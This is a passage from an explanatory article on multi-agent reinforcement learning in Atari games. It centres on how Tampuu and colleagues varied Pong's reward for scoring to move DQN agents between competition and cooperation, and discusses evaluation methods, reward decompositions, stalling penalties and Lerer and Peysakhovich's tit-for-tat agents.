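The transferred agents did clearly better in *Double Dunk*, *Space Invaders* and *Tennis*. Saadat and Zhao also rescaled the rewards from the last 100 episodes to a 0–1 range and compared the averages. The transferred agents' advantage was 0.65 in *Double Dunk*, 0.61 in *Surround*, 0.59 in *Boxing*, 0.52 in *Tennis* and 0.47 in *Space Invaders*. In *Pong* it was −0.075, a very slight disadvantage. The other environments fell between 0.08 and 0.26. Two-player training also took 27% less time on average, mainly because the frozen layers needed no updating, but that figure excludes the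 10 million steps of single-player training.

These gains are hard to interpret. Each agent earned its rewards against its own past copies, so a high reward in a competitive game may mean that the copy was weak. *Space Invaders* is less affected, since its points come from shooting invaders. Matches between the transferred agents and those trained from scratch would have compared them more fairly. The transferred agents also had far more training in total, because the two-player phase lasted at most 4 million steps. Each two-player episode stopped after 200 steps, about 13 seconds of play, which left little time for long-term tactics.

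Saadat and Zhao suggest that *Pong* gained nothing because transfer helps less in simpler games. They measured how much the bytes in memory changed during play, and games with more change tended to benefit more, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation rises to 0.71 without *Surround*, but this is weak support because it depends on leaving out one of ten points for not fitting. The shortcut may also explain the result, since an agent that has learned to exploit the built-in paddle has learned little that helps against a copy of itself, which moves differently.

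Single-player results are evidence that an algorithm can learn a game's controls and basic skills, but they are poor evidence that the resulting agent can play with or against another learner.

### Games with no single-player mode

Some two-player games have no built-in opponent and no published single-player scores. The researcher then has to measure skill in other ways, and the *Pong* results suggest that testing against one opponent is not enough.

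An agent should at least beat a random player. Even this check can catch failures, as it did with the self-play agents that did worse than random in *Joust*. But passing it proves little. In *Pong*, for example, a random paddle almost never hits the ball, so an agent can beat it with a few lucky returns.

Scripted players are more demanding, and they can replace the human in the normalised score. Suppose that, against a particular script, a random player averages −20, a second copy of the script averages 0, and the agent averages +12. The agent's score is (12 + 20)/(0 + 20), or 160% of the script's level. It helps to write at least two scripts that differ in any cue the agent might exploit, as Neuwirth and Riley did with their two trackers, because a large gap between the agent's results against them is a warning sign that the agent relies on that cue.

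Held-out opponents are players that the agent never met in training, such as agents from separate training runs. He and colleagues also froze an agent and trained a new opponent to beat it. Against the standard DQN agent, the new opponent reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps. Agents from later in the self-play runs were harder to beat. Training a new opponent against each agent is the most informative of the tests, but it also takes the most compute. In a cooperative game, held-out partners serve the same purpose as held-out opponents, because two agents that trained together may have developed habits that other agents don't share.

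The agent should also be able to play from both sides. When Blüml and colleagues swapped the boxers' starting positions in *Boxing*, DQN's score fell from 92 to 47. In *Pong*, He and colleagues avoided this problem by periodically assigning the agent a random side and mirroring the screen when necessary.

A researcher can sometimes turn part of a two-player game into a single-player exercise. Neuwirth and Riley built a version of *Pong* with no opponent, and so no second paddle to copy, in which balls appeared on the far side at random positions and speeds. The share of balls that an agent returns measures the skill that the study requires it to have already.

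### Can a game be too easy?

One could argue that the criterion favours the wrong games. If an agent can master a game alone, perhaps the other player hardly matters and agents have little to learn from interacting. A harder game might force agents to pay attention to each other.

An agent that can beat a scripted opponent may still have much to learn about beating one that adapts. In the *Pong* experiments, the standard DQN agent had mastered single-player *Pong* by any published measure, yet it lost almost every point to some of the self-play agents. In He and colleagues' chain, each new agent tended to need more training than the last to beat its predecessor, so the opponents were still improving. Choosing a difficult game does not guarantee interaction, since two agents in a hard maze can spend their time navigating it without affecting each other.

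The objection is stronger for cooperative play. Two paddles that never miss would keep the ball in play until the time limit, whatever their rewards, so researchers could no longer use rally length to tell a weak incentive to cooperate from a strong one. The Tartu agents did not keep every rally going that long, partly because they took a random action 1% of the time during testing. If rallies reach the limit under several rewards, researchers can speed up the ball or shrink the paddles, as long as they make the same change for every reward setting.

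## Criterion three: a competitive game whose rewards can be switched

Tampuu and colleagues wanted a naturally competitive game that they could make cooperative with a simple change of reward. *Pong* normally gives +1 to the player who gets the ball past the other and −1 to the player who misses it. The researchers changed only these numbers to create "several very different games within the same *Pong* environment".

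The game needs a competitive mode because opposed rewards have no effect unless the players can hurt each other. A researcher could reward each *Freeway* player for the other's failures, but neither player could do anything to cause them. *Pong* players can aim the ball away from the other paddle. DQN had already learned single-player *Pong* with the same +1 and −1 rewards, so the competitive version was a known starting point.

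The change to the rewards should be simple, so that the researcher does not have to specify cooperative behaviour. *Pong* already detects when the ball goes out and who missed it, so only the rewards for that event need to change. If a researcher instead rewarded gentle, straight returns, the agents might well learn to make them, but only because the reward specified them. The Tartu group penalised lost balls and left the agents to work out how to avoid losing them.

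### The reward table and its two parts

In the general scheme, the scorer gets ρ and the other player gets −1:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

Each pair of rewards is the sum of a shared part S, which both players receive, and an opposed part D, which the scorer gains and the other player loses:

S + D = ρ
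S − D = −1

Adding the two equations gives S = (ρ − 1)/2, and subtracting them gives D = (ρ + 1)/2.

| ρ | Shared part | Opposed part | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | ±0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | ±0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | ±0.25 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The scheme blends two games, with weights that always add up to 1. The purely competitive game has rewards (+1, −1) and weight (1 + ρ)/2, and the purely cooperative game has rewards (−1, −1) and weight (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.5, the blend is three-quarters competitive. The same method works for any game for which a researcher can write one competitive and one cooperative reward.

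The split also applies to a whole match. If the players contest N points and one of them wins n, that player's total reward, without discounting, is

nρ − (N − n) = N(ρ − 1)/2 + (2n − N)(ρ + 1)/2.

The first term depends only on the total number of points played, and the second only on the difference in score. At ρ = 0.5, a player who wins 21–15 gets −9 from the first term and +4.5 from the second, for a total of −4.5. The loser gets −13.5. The winner finishes above zero only if the loser scores 10 points or fewer.

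The sign of the shared part of the reward also matters. Tampuu and colleagues considered rewarding both players whenever the ball went out, but expected nothing interesting to result. If each player received +1, the game would be common-payoff, as it is at ρ = −1, but the best policy would be to serve and then avoid the ball. Penalising both players gives them the common goal of keeping the ball in play, which takes skill.

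### The same split in game theory

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every two-player game in this way. If A and B are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first term is a team game, in which the players always receive the same payoff, and the second is a zero-sum game. The split is unique because each pair of payoffs gives two equations with two unknowns, as with *Pong*. An earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), calls the two parts the equal payoff and the payoff advantage.

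Their example is a town with two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, and the first earns $300 and the second $100. These earnings split into a shared part of $200 each and an opposed part of ±$100. If the second vendor went to the airport, the first would earn $600 and the second $80, which is a shared part of $340 each and an opposed part of ±$260. The move would raise the shared part by $140, but the second vendor will not agree to it because their loss from the opposed part would grow by $160.

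Kalai and Kalai also use the split to calculate a fair outcome, in which the second vendor goes to the airport and the first pays $160 in compensation. That outcome requires binding agreements and side payments, which agents playing *Pong* cannot make. The split itself is the useful part for choosing a test game, because it shows how much of each incentive a reward scheme contains.

### Incentives at each value of ρ

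At ρ = 1, the shared part is zero. The pair neither gains nor loses from a long rally, and only the difference in score counts.

When ρ is between 0 and 1, each point gives the scorer ρ but lowers the pair's total reward by 1 − ρ. This is a social dilemma, since the pair does best if the ball never goes out, but either player can gain by putting it past the other. A player who wins a share p of the points earns pρ − (1 − p) per point on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/(1 + ρ). That threshold is always above 50%, so two equally good players both lose reward on average. It is 57% at ρ = 0.75, 67% at ρ = 0.5 and 80% at ρ = 0.25.

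When ρ, the reward for scoring, is at most 0 but above −1, no reward is positive, so neither player can do better than an endless rally. If the ball goes out, however, each still prefers scoring to conceding, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Consider a player who can either take a certain winning shot or return the ball gently. After a gentle return, the other player takes a winning shot with probability q; otherwise the rally goes on forever. The winning shot earns ρ and the gentle return earns −q on average, so the shot is better whenever q is greater than −ρ. That threshold is 25% at ρ = −0.25 and 75% at ρ = −0.75.

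This calculation ignores later points and discounting, but it explains why cooperation should be harder to learn near 0 than near −1. Beginners miss most balls, so the rally will probably end soon and a beginner gains little by protecting it. In the Tartu experiments, very long rallies appeared only at ρ = −0.75 and −1. A researcher who tested only ρ = −0.25 might conclude that the agents could not cooperate, although an endless rally was already the best outcome for both at that value.

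At ρ = −1, the opposed part disappears, so any remaining failure comes from poor skill or poor coordination.

### Other ways to mix rewards

The simplest alternative is to give each player the sum of both players' rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used this to train cooperative agents:

Rᵢ = R₁ + R₂.

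Summing the two players' rewards cancels the opposed part and doubles the shared part. Ordinary *Pong* has no shared part, so every reward becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the agents have nothing to learn from. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided this by starting from a version that pays +1 for scoring and −2 for conceding, which is the ρ = 0.5 scheme with both rewards doubled. Summing those rewards gives each player −1, which is the Tartu group's cooperative scheme.

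Summing the rewards works without such preparation in their other game, *Coins*. Two players move around a 5 × 5 board and get a reward of 1 for each coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. With summed rewards, both players get +1 when either takes a coin of their own colour and −1 when either takes a coin of the other's colour, so both do better by leaving each other's coins alone.

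Summing the rewards ignores how they are divided between the players, so 10 for one and 0 for the other is as good as 5 each. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider this reasonable for symmetric games but point out that people also care about the division. They also argue that the usual convergence guarantees of single-agent learning apply to summed rewards, because the two players are equivalent to one "super-agent". That is true if one learner chooses both players' actions, but independent learners can still get stuck. In the three-action game described earlier, they shared every reward and still ended up with 4 instead of 10.

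A researcher can also give each player a weighted average of its own reward and the other's:

rᵢ′ = (1 − w)rᵢ + w·rⱼ.

A player's own reward is S + D and the other player's is S − D, where S is the shared part and D is the opposed part. If each player receives a mix weighted 1 − w on its own reward and w on the other's, the mix equals S + (1 − 2w)D. Raising w leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the opposed part, which reaches zero at w = ½. Above ½, the opposed part changes sign, and each player would prefer that the other win.

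| Switch | Shared part | Opposed part | Result in ordinary *Pong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of ρ for scoring | (ρ − 1)/2 | ±(ρ + 1)/2 | Any blend from zero-sum to common-payoff |
| Sum of both rewards | 2S | 0 | Every reward is 0 |
| Weighted average | S | ±(1 − 2w)D | Zero-sum, and every reward is 0 at w = ½ |

Unlike the sum or the average, the ρ scheme can make a zero-sum game cooperative, because it changes the two players' combined reward for an event. Weighting is the better choice for a game that already has a shared part, since one formula then covers every event.

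*Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019) presents a platform of 35 multi-agent games and classifies reward schemes by their effects instead of their formulas. It credits the *Pong* study with the term "reward scheme". In its definitions, Rₓ is player x's total reward in an episode and πₓ is that player's policy. A derivative of zero means that changing the policy does not change the reward. The examples in the last column are not from *Arena*.

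| Scheme | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learnable | ∂Rₓ/∂πₓ = 0 for every player | Ordinary *Pong* with summed rewards |
| Isolated | ∂Rₓ/∂πᵧ = 0 for every other player y | *Freeway* |
| Competitive | ∂(sum of all R)/∂πₓ = 0 | *Pong* at ρ = 1 |
| Collaborative | ∂Rᵧ/∂Rₓ ≥ 0 for every pair | *Pong* at ρ = −1 |
| Mixed | None of the above | *Pong* between ρ = −1 and 1 |

The conditions must hold for every policy and every random seed, so a single exception moves a game into another class. This strictness helps catch mistakes, and *Arena* includes an option to check whether a custom reward function belongs to the intended class. But the classes are too coarse for studying the transition from competition to cooperation, because ρ = 0.9 and ρ = −0.9 both count as mixed.

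*Arena* also lets researchers combine reward schemes. In one example, four robot ants form two teams. Each ant gets an isolated reward for learning to walk, and teammates share a reward for pushing a box. A similar reward for learning basic skills would be risky in *Pong*. Suppose each hit earned a bonus of 0.1. A rally with 10 hits by each player would then give both players 1, as much as winning a point, and the game would no longer be zero-sum at ρ = 1. The bonus would not be isolated either, because a player can hit the ball again only if the other returns it.

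### Rewards that change size

The rewards in the ρ scheme get smaller towards the middle of the range. A researcher can even them out by multiplying both rewards by 2/(1 + |ρ|), which keeps the sum of the absolute values of the four entries in the reward table at 4. The shared and opposed parts then change one at a time. As ρ falls from 1 to 0, the opposed part stays at ±1 while the shared part goes from 0 to −1. As ρ falls from 0 to −1, the shared part stays at −1 while the opposed part shrinks to 0.

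Multiplying all of a player's rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it can change how well an agent learns. It can also cause problems with reward clipping, a common step in Atari training that limits each reward to between −1 and +1. Black and colleagues clipped rewards this way during training. At ρ = 0.5, the rescaled rewards are +0.67 and −1.33. Clipping changes −1.33 to −1, so the agents actually train at ρ = 0.67. Clipping would change Lerer and Peysakhovich's +1 and −2 to +1 and −1, the rewards of ordinary competitive *Pong*.

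A researcher who made this mistake would see agents compete under a reward meant to discourage competition, and might blame the learning algorithm. Multiplying the rewards by 1/(1 + |ρ|) instead keeps them all within the range. Recording the rewards just before they enter the learning algorithm also helps, because those values show the experiment's actual ρ.

### When not playing is the best policy

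When ρ is 0 or below, the highest possible total reward is 0, and a player can get it by refusing to serve. The cooperative *Pong* agents learned to delay the serve for this reason. Their reward was meant to encourage long rallies, but it also encouraged any other way of keeping the ball from going out.

The same problem exists when ρ is between 0 and 1. The player who scores the first point gets ρ and the serve. Against an equally good opponent, that player then loses an average of (1 − ρ)/2 per further point, or 0.25 at ρ = 0.5, so the best plan is to score once and never serve again. The Tartu agents still chose to serve at positive values of ρ, perhaps because DQN overestimates future rewards. In the competitive version, their estimates of future reward were usually about +0.5, when the correct value for two equal players is 0.

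If a researcher measures cooperation by counting lost balls per minute, two agents that refuse to serve for a minute will seem to cooperate perfectly. Hits per rally is a better measure because it ignores the time between rallies. The cleanest fix is for the program to press fire as soon as a serve is due, at every value of ρ. This changes the controls slightly, but equally in all the versions being compared.

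A positive shared reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. The maze game *Entombed* has no official scoring for two players, so Black and colleagues wrote competitive and cooperative versions of the scoring. In the cooperative version, both players get 1 point for passing each of five sections of a stage, and also when a stage restarts. Because a stage restarts after a player loses a life, this rewards the players for dying. If dying is quicker than reaching the next section, two agents could learn to die on purpose.

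### The serve timer in today's *Pong*

The *Pong* pages in the Farama Foundation's PettingZoo and ALE documentation describe a rule that the Tartu group's version did not have. A player who does not serve within two seconds of receiving the ball gets −1, and the timer starts again. According to both pages, this penalty means the game is no longer purely zero-sum.

The fine presumably leaves the other player's reward at 0. The reward pair (−1, 0) is the sum of a shared −0.5 and an opposed ±0.5. The fine therefore adds a shared part to the zero-sum game and an opposed part to the common-payoff game, so the games at the ends of the ρ scale are no longer strictly zero-sum and common-payoff.

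Suppose that ρ = −1 and rallies last three seconds. If the server holds the ball for six seconds, the server is fined three times and loses 3, while the other player loses nothing. If they play two rallies in that time, each player loses 2. The server therefore prefers to play, but the pair loses 4 in total by playing and only 3 by waiting. The two players no longer have the same interests, even though the researcher set ρ to make them identical.

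The competitive agents of 2015 took an average of 114 time steps (about 7.6 seconds) to serve, so they would also have incurred the penalty several times per point unless they had learned to serve sooner.

To apply the ρ scheme to this version, a researcher can write a reward wrapper, a short program that sits between the game and the agents and replaces each reward. It should look at both players' rewards together:

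| Original rewards (left, right) | Event | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | Left player scores | (ρ, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | Right player scores | (−1, ρ) |
| (−1, 0) | Left player serves late | (0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | Right player serves late | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Neither | (0, 0) |

A wrapper that used only one player's reward at a time could not distinguish a late serve from a lost point, because that player gets −1 either way. If it treated every −1 as a lost point, it would give the opponent ρ after a late serve, even though the opponent had not scored. At ρ = −1, both players would get −1 for one player's delay.

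PettingZoo's simultaneous interface suits this job because it returns both rewards after each step, whereas the turn-by-turn interface returns them one agent at a time. Frame skipping should not cause confusion, because a lost point and the penalty that follows it are two seconds, or 120 frames, apart and cannot fall within the same group of four. The wrapper has to come before any reward clipping, and it should stop with an error if it receives a reward pair that is not in the table. Removing the penalty brings back the incentive to hold the ball, so the program should also serve automatically.

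The documentation alone does not settle whether the installed game imposes the penalty. The current version of *Pong* is version 3, but the version history on the same pages lists "No action timer" as the change in version 2. That entry may refer to some other timer, or the description of the penalty may be out of date. Reading PettingZoo's Python files may not help either. The source code on the Farama Foundation's *Basketball Pong* page, for a game on the same cartridge, only selects a game mode and sets no rewards, so any penalty must come from lower-level code. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* list no change to Atari rewards in version 1.25 or in version 1.26, released in April 2026.

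A direct test takes a few minutes:

1. Keep one paddle still until the other player scores.
2. Make the player who is due to serve do nothing for ten seconds, with random repetition of actions turned off.
3. Record both players' rewards at every step. If the timer is active, (−1, 0) or (0, −1) should appear about every two seconds. If it is not, both rewards should stay at 0.
4. Repeat the test with the players swapped, and again after any software update.

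### Stalling penalties in four other games

Black and colleagues added a stalling penalty to *Tennis*, *Double Dunk*, *Othello* and *Video Checkers* that is harsher than the one in *Pong*, because the player loses the whole game after several hundred idle frames. This works well in a competitive game, where losing is the worst result, but it can encourage stalling once a researcher changes the rewards.

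Suppose, for example, that a researcher makes *Tennis* cooperative in the same way as *Pong*, with a penalty of 1 for both players whenever either loses a point. A random player loses the single-player game by about 24 points, so a full match has at least that many, and two agents this weak would each lose 24 or more. If stalling ends the match for a smaller penalty, they can avoid most of those losses by standing still. Discounting weakens this incentive, because the later losses are far away, but does not remove it. Agents cannot avoid losses this way under the *Pong* fine, because the match continues and they keep being fined.

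These penalties are also harder to detect. A late serve in *Pong* should produce a distinctive pair of rewards, but a player who stalls in *Othello* receives the same negative reward as for an ordinary defeat. A wrapper that uses only the rewards may therefore be unable to distinguish stalling from losing. The researcher can instead count the frames since the last serve or move and, before the limit, serve automatically in *Tennis* or play a random legal move in *Othello* and *Video Checkers*. The results should include the number of these interventions, because an agent that needs many of them has learned to avoid playing.

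## What the reward switch did in Pong

Tampuu and colleagues trained a pair of DQN agents at each of nine values of ρ, the reward for scoring, from +1 down to −1 in steps of 0.25. An agent that conceded a point always received −1. Each agent had its own network, with DeepMind's published design and settings, and chose among four actions: up, down, stand still, and fire, which serves the ball. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million time steps and stayed there for the rest of the 12.5 million.

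After each of the 50 epochs, the two agents played ten test games to 21 points, now with only 1% random actions. The group used an emulator's debugger to find the places in the console's memory that record bounces, and calculated three measures:

- Paddle-bounces per point: how many times the paddles hit the ball before someone misses it.
- Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce: how many times the ball hits the top or bottom wall on its way from one paddle to the other. Steep shots bounce more than straight ones.
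- Serving time per point: how many time steps pass before the player who has just scored serves again. There are 15 steps in a second of play.

These were the averages after the last epoch, with the spread across the ten test games:

| ρ | Paddle-bounces | Wall-bounces | Serving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 114 ± 40 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 129 ± 39 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 148 ± 41 |
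| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 276 ± 39 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 408 ± 101 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 449 ± 100 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 433 ± 99 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 592 ± 302 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 393 ± 139 |

### The two ends of the scale

At ρ = 1, the agents first missed every ball, then gradually learned to return even fast ones. Either agent could win, no matter which one served. An agent's estimate of its future reward fell when the ball approached and rose when the ball moved away, and it changed more for faster balls. The estimate also rose slightly as soon as the agent served, which is why these agents learned to serve promptly.

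At ρ = −1, the agents learned to hit the ball straight across the screen, so it almost never touched a wall. In the longest rallies, both paddles sat at the top edge, where random actions do less harm. In the middle of the screen, two of the four actions move the paddle out of line, but at the top edge only "down" does, and the agents corrected that move at the next step. Part of their strategy was therefore a response to the randomness in their own actions.

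### The jump in rally length

In the researchers' table, rallies averaged 6 hits at ρ = −0.5 and about 410 at −0.75. There was no comparable jump at 0, although an endless rally is the best outcome for both players at every value from 0 down. The jump between −0.5 and −0.75 contradicts their Robohub article for a general audience, *How friendly is your AI?*, where they wrote that the transition seemed to happen "without abrupt changes".

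The average of 410 is a poor guide to the length of a typical rally, since the spread is larger than the average. A few very long rallies can produce such an average. For example, a match with 29 rallies of 6 hits and one of 12,000 averages 406 hits per rally. Tampuu and colleagues reported in the 2017 version that the fully cooperative agents fell into straight passing in every game but not in every rally, and that the agents at −0.75 did so less often. The share of rallies longer than, say, 100 hits would have measured this better than the average.

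Over the rest of the scale, rally length is a poor guide to the incentives. It falls to its lowest value, 4.31, at ρ = 0 and then rises again, so it is almost the same at ρ = 0.5 (6.93) and ρ = −0.5 (6.20). A researcher who compared only the rally lengths at those two settings might conclude that the reward for scoring hardly mattered. The other two measures show a clear difference, since the agents at −0.5 took about three times as long to serve and hit the walls much less often than at 0.5.

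Rallies of six or seven hits can come from two players who attack and defend well, or from two who attack less and defend less well. It is not clear whether changes in attacking or defending made rallies shortest near 0. The total size of the rewards was smallest there in 2015, so the agents may have learned less. They also had less practice than the competitive pairs, because they did not serve voluntarily and had to wait for a random action to restart play. But the agents at −0.5 had less practice for the same reason and still kept the ball in play longer, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

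### Agents that would not serve

An agent that never chooses to fire can serve the ball only through a random action. In the test games, 1% of actions were random and one in four of those was "fire", so the chance of serving was 0.01 × 0.25 = 1/400 per step, and the average wait was 400 steps (27 seconds). Tampuu and colleagues give a figure slightly above 400. The measured serving times are close to that figure for every ρ of 0 or below, so these agents had learned not to serve at all. According to Robohub, the cooperative agents learned to avoid serving before they learned to pass the ball straight, and rallied only when "forced" to serve.

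The figure of 400 therefore depends on the test settings. With 5% random actions, the same agents would have waited about 80 steps, and with none, the match would have stopped after the first point. An agent that never presses fire can do nothing more to avoid serving, so the differences among the results for the five lowest values of ρ are not evidence about incentives. The 592 at ρ = −0.75 is probably due to chance rather than greater reluctance to serve, since the spread is 302.

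For positive ρ, serving time is more informative. It rises from 114 steps at ρ = 1 to 276 at ρ = 0.25, as one would expect if serving becomes less attractive. Below ρ = 1, equally matched players lose reward on average in a rally, yet the agents still served. One possible reason is that they overestimated their rewards. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can still be worthwhile when the opponent's paddle is badly placed. Both explanations could be true, and recording the opponent's position at each serve could test the second.

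### Wall-bounces as a sign of aggression

The 2017 version treats steep shots as a sign of aggressive play. The figures fit this reading well from ρ = 0 down, where wall-bounces fall steadily from 0.78 to 0.01 as the advantage of scoring over conceding shrinks. They don't fit it for positive ρ, because the table's highest value, 1.11, occurs at ρ = 0.25, where a point is worth only a quarter of what it is worth at ρ = 1.

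Some of this gap comes from how the measure works. The serve often hits a wall before it reaches a paddle, and that bounce raises the ratio more when rallies are short. If every serve hit a wall once, this would add 1/4.49 = 0.22 to the ratio at ρ = 0.25 and 1/7.15 = 0.14 at ρ = 1. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.89 and 0.73, so the serve accounts for at most about a third of the gap.

Tampuu and colleagues argue that an agent should always try to score when ρ is 0 or more, because scoring is never penalized and avoids the risk of conceding. If so, the number of wall-bounces should be about equally high for ρ from 0 to 1, as the 2017 version reports. The peak at 0.25 in the earlier table was probably an accident of how one pair of agents learned.

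### How reliable the figures are

Both versions mention different random seeds for the ten test games, but neither mentions repeated training. As far as the published methods show, each row of the table describes one pair of agents. The spread shows how much that pair varied from game to game, and a second pair trained with the same rewards might have played quite differently. The drop from 6.93 to 4.49 hits between ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 is large compared with the spread, which shows that these two pairs played differently but not that the rewards caused the difference. A trend across several values of ρ, such as the steady fall in wall-bounces for ρ below 0, is better evidence than any single step.

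The 2017 version partly supports the 2015 result. It rescaled the rewards for the intermediate values of ρ and retrained those agents, and rally length again jumped at ρ = −0.75. (One passage prints this as 0.75, but the discussion and the figure caption make clear that the value is negative.) However, in two of the ten test games at −0.75, the agents never settled into straight passing, whereas in 2015 wall-bounces were close to zero in all ten.

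The value of ρ at which cooperation begins may depend on the algorithm. DQN overestimates future rewards, and Tampuu and colleagues thought that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ and earlier in training. The 2017 version adds that biased estimates do not necessarily lead to a bad policy. An agent chooses by comparing the values of its actions, so an error that raises them all equally does not change its choice. Either way, −0.75 is the value at which these DQN agents began to cooperate when trained for 12.5 million steps, and it should not be quoted as a general threshold for cooperation.

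The group stopped there because the agents' estimates had levelled off. Before training, it had set aside 500 game situations, and after each epoch it recorded the value each network gave to its best action in them. Stable values show that learning has slowed, but the agents at −0.5 might still have found straight passing by chance later.

### Were the competitive agents any good?

Tampuu and colleagues also tested the competitive agents against players they had not faced in training. One was a DQN agent that had trained against the game's built-in paddle. This agent was better in the early epochs, because the built-in paddle could already play, while the competitive agents had only each other to learn from. After 50 epochs, the competitive agent won by an average of 21–2.

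The other opponents were four versions of a script that moved its paddle toward the ball's height. They differed in how often they could change action, from every frame to every fourth frame. The agent from the pair lost to the fastest version by 1.3 points on average, beat the next by 4.3, and beat the other two 21–2. The agent trained against the built-in paddle lost on average to all four. The DQN agents acted on every fourth frame, so losing narrowly to a script that could act four times as often is a good result.

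These matches show that the rallies at ρ = 1 ended after seven hits because the players attacked well, not because they could barely play. The same test would have been most useful at ρ = 0, where it could have shown whether short rallies came from weak play, but the group reported it only for the competitive agents. An agent with no reward for scoring may defend well without trying to win, so the share of the script's shots that it returns would be a fairer measure than the final score.

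### The *Pong* Player's Dilemma

When the Tartu group varied ρ, the two players in each pair had the same reward scheme and had trained together. The Robohub article lists what happens if one agent competes and the other cooperates among its open questions. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in a game they called the *Pong* Player's Dilemma, in which scoring earns +1 and conceding earns −2 (the Tartu scheme at ρ = 0.5, with both rewards doubled).

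They trained agents in two ways, with 18 replicates. In selfish training, each agent received its own reward. In cooperative training, each received the sum of both players' rewards, which matches ρ = −1. They used A3C instead of DQN and trained for 38,000 games. The selfish agents learned to attack, while the cooperative ones hit the ball gently back and forth. This repeats the Tartu group's contrast between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −1 with another algorithm and, more importantly, with many training runs.

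The researchers then froze the policies and matched them against each other in games of fixed length, with 1,000 games per pairing. They also entered a third kind of player, based on tit-for-tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move. Each cell in this table gives the average total reward of the player named on the left:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
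|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −1 | −26 | −4 |
| Defector | 13 | −7 | −4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | −11 | −2 |

A defector here is an agent trained selfishly. The payoffs for cooperators and defectors form a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives a higher payoff against both a cooperator (13 instead of −1) and a defector (−7 instead of −26), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

The rewards also show how many balls each pair lost, because every lost ball gives one player +1 and the other −2, which lowers the pair's total by 1. Two cooperators lost about 2 balls per game, and two defectors lost about 14. When a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator kept returning the ball gently while the defector tried to win. They lost about 13 balls per game, and the defector won nearly all of them.

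A game in which one player exploits the other has almost the same number of lost balls as a game between two defectors. All three Tartu measures combine both players' behaviour, so they might not show the difference either. This wasn't a problem in 2015, when both agents had the same incentives, but a study that mixes different kinds of agents should record hits, steep shots and points separately for each player.

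### Tit-for-tat with a paddle

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player can see whether the other cooperated. In *Pong*, there is no button for cooperation, and many different paddle movements lead to the same harmless return. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore judged a partner's moves by their consequences:

1. The agent compares its partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they are the same, it does nothing.
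2. If they differ, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
3. The agent adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

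A simpler player, called Grim, switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner did anything that its own cooperative policy would not have done. Two Grim players scored −7 each, the same as two defectors, because they treated harmless differences in movement as attacks. A behavioural measure that counts departures from some ideal sequence of moves would also misclassify these differences as attacks.

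Tit-for-tat did much better. It scored −2 with a copy of itself and lost 11 against a defector, whereas a pure cooperator lost 26. How strongly it encouraged its partner to cooperate is less certain. According to the summary of results, a partner did 2.5 points better by cooperating with it than by defecting, but in the full payoffs both choices earned −4. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) ran a new tournament with the same trained agents in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* and found an advantage of 2.6. Even that is small in a game where a defector gains 14 by exploiting a pure cooperator, but tit-for-tat clearly removed most of the temptation to defect.

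The second tournament introduced a player that ignores its partner's moves and looks only at its own total reward. It cooperates while that total stays above a threshold, which it sets by simulating games against cooperators and defectors. This needs much less computation than judging individual moves, and it worked about as well. Partners did 3.3 points better by cooperating.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the rewards again. A player who conceded a point now had a 10% chance of losing 20 and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was still 2. In games of 1,000 steps, the reward-watching player became easy to exploit, because a defector could score several times before the first large loss revealed the defection. Its partners now did 5.7 points *worse* by cooperating than by defecting, while partners of the tit-for-tat player still did 2.5 points better. Changing only the rewards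 in *Pong* could therefore also make bad behaviour harder to detect, a use the Tartu group had not planned.

### Learning to reciprocate

All these matches used frozen policies. A harder test is whether a selfish agent that is still learning will learn to cooperate because its partner punishes defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that this can happen in *Coins*, their small grid game. New selfish agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat player, and both players then earned more.

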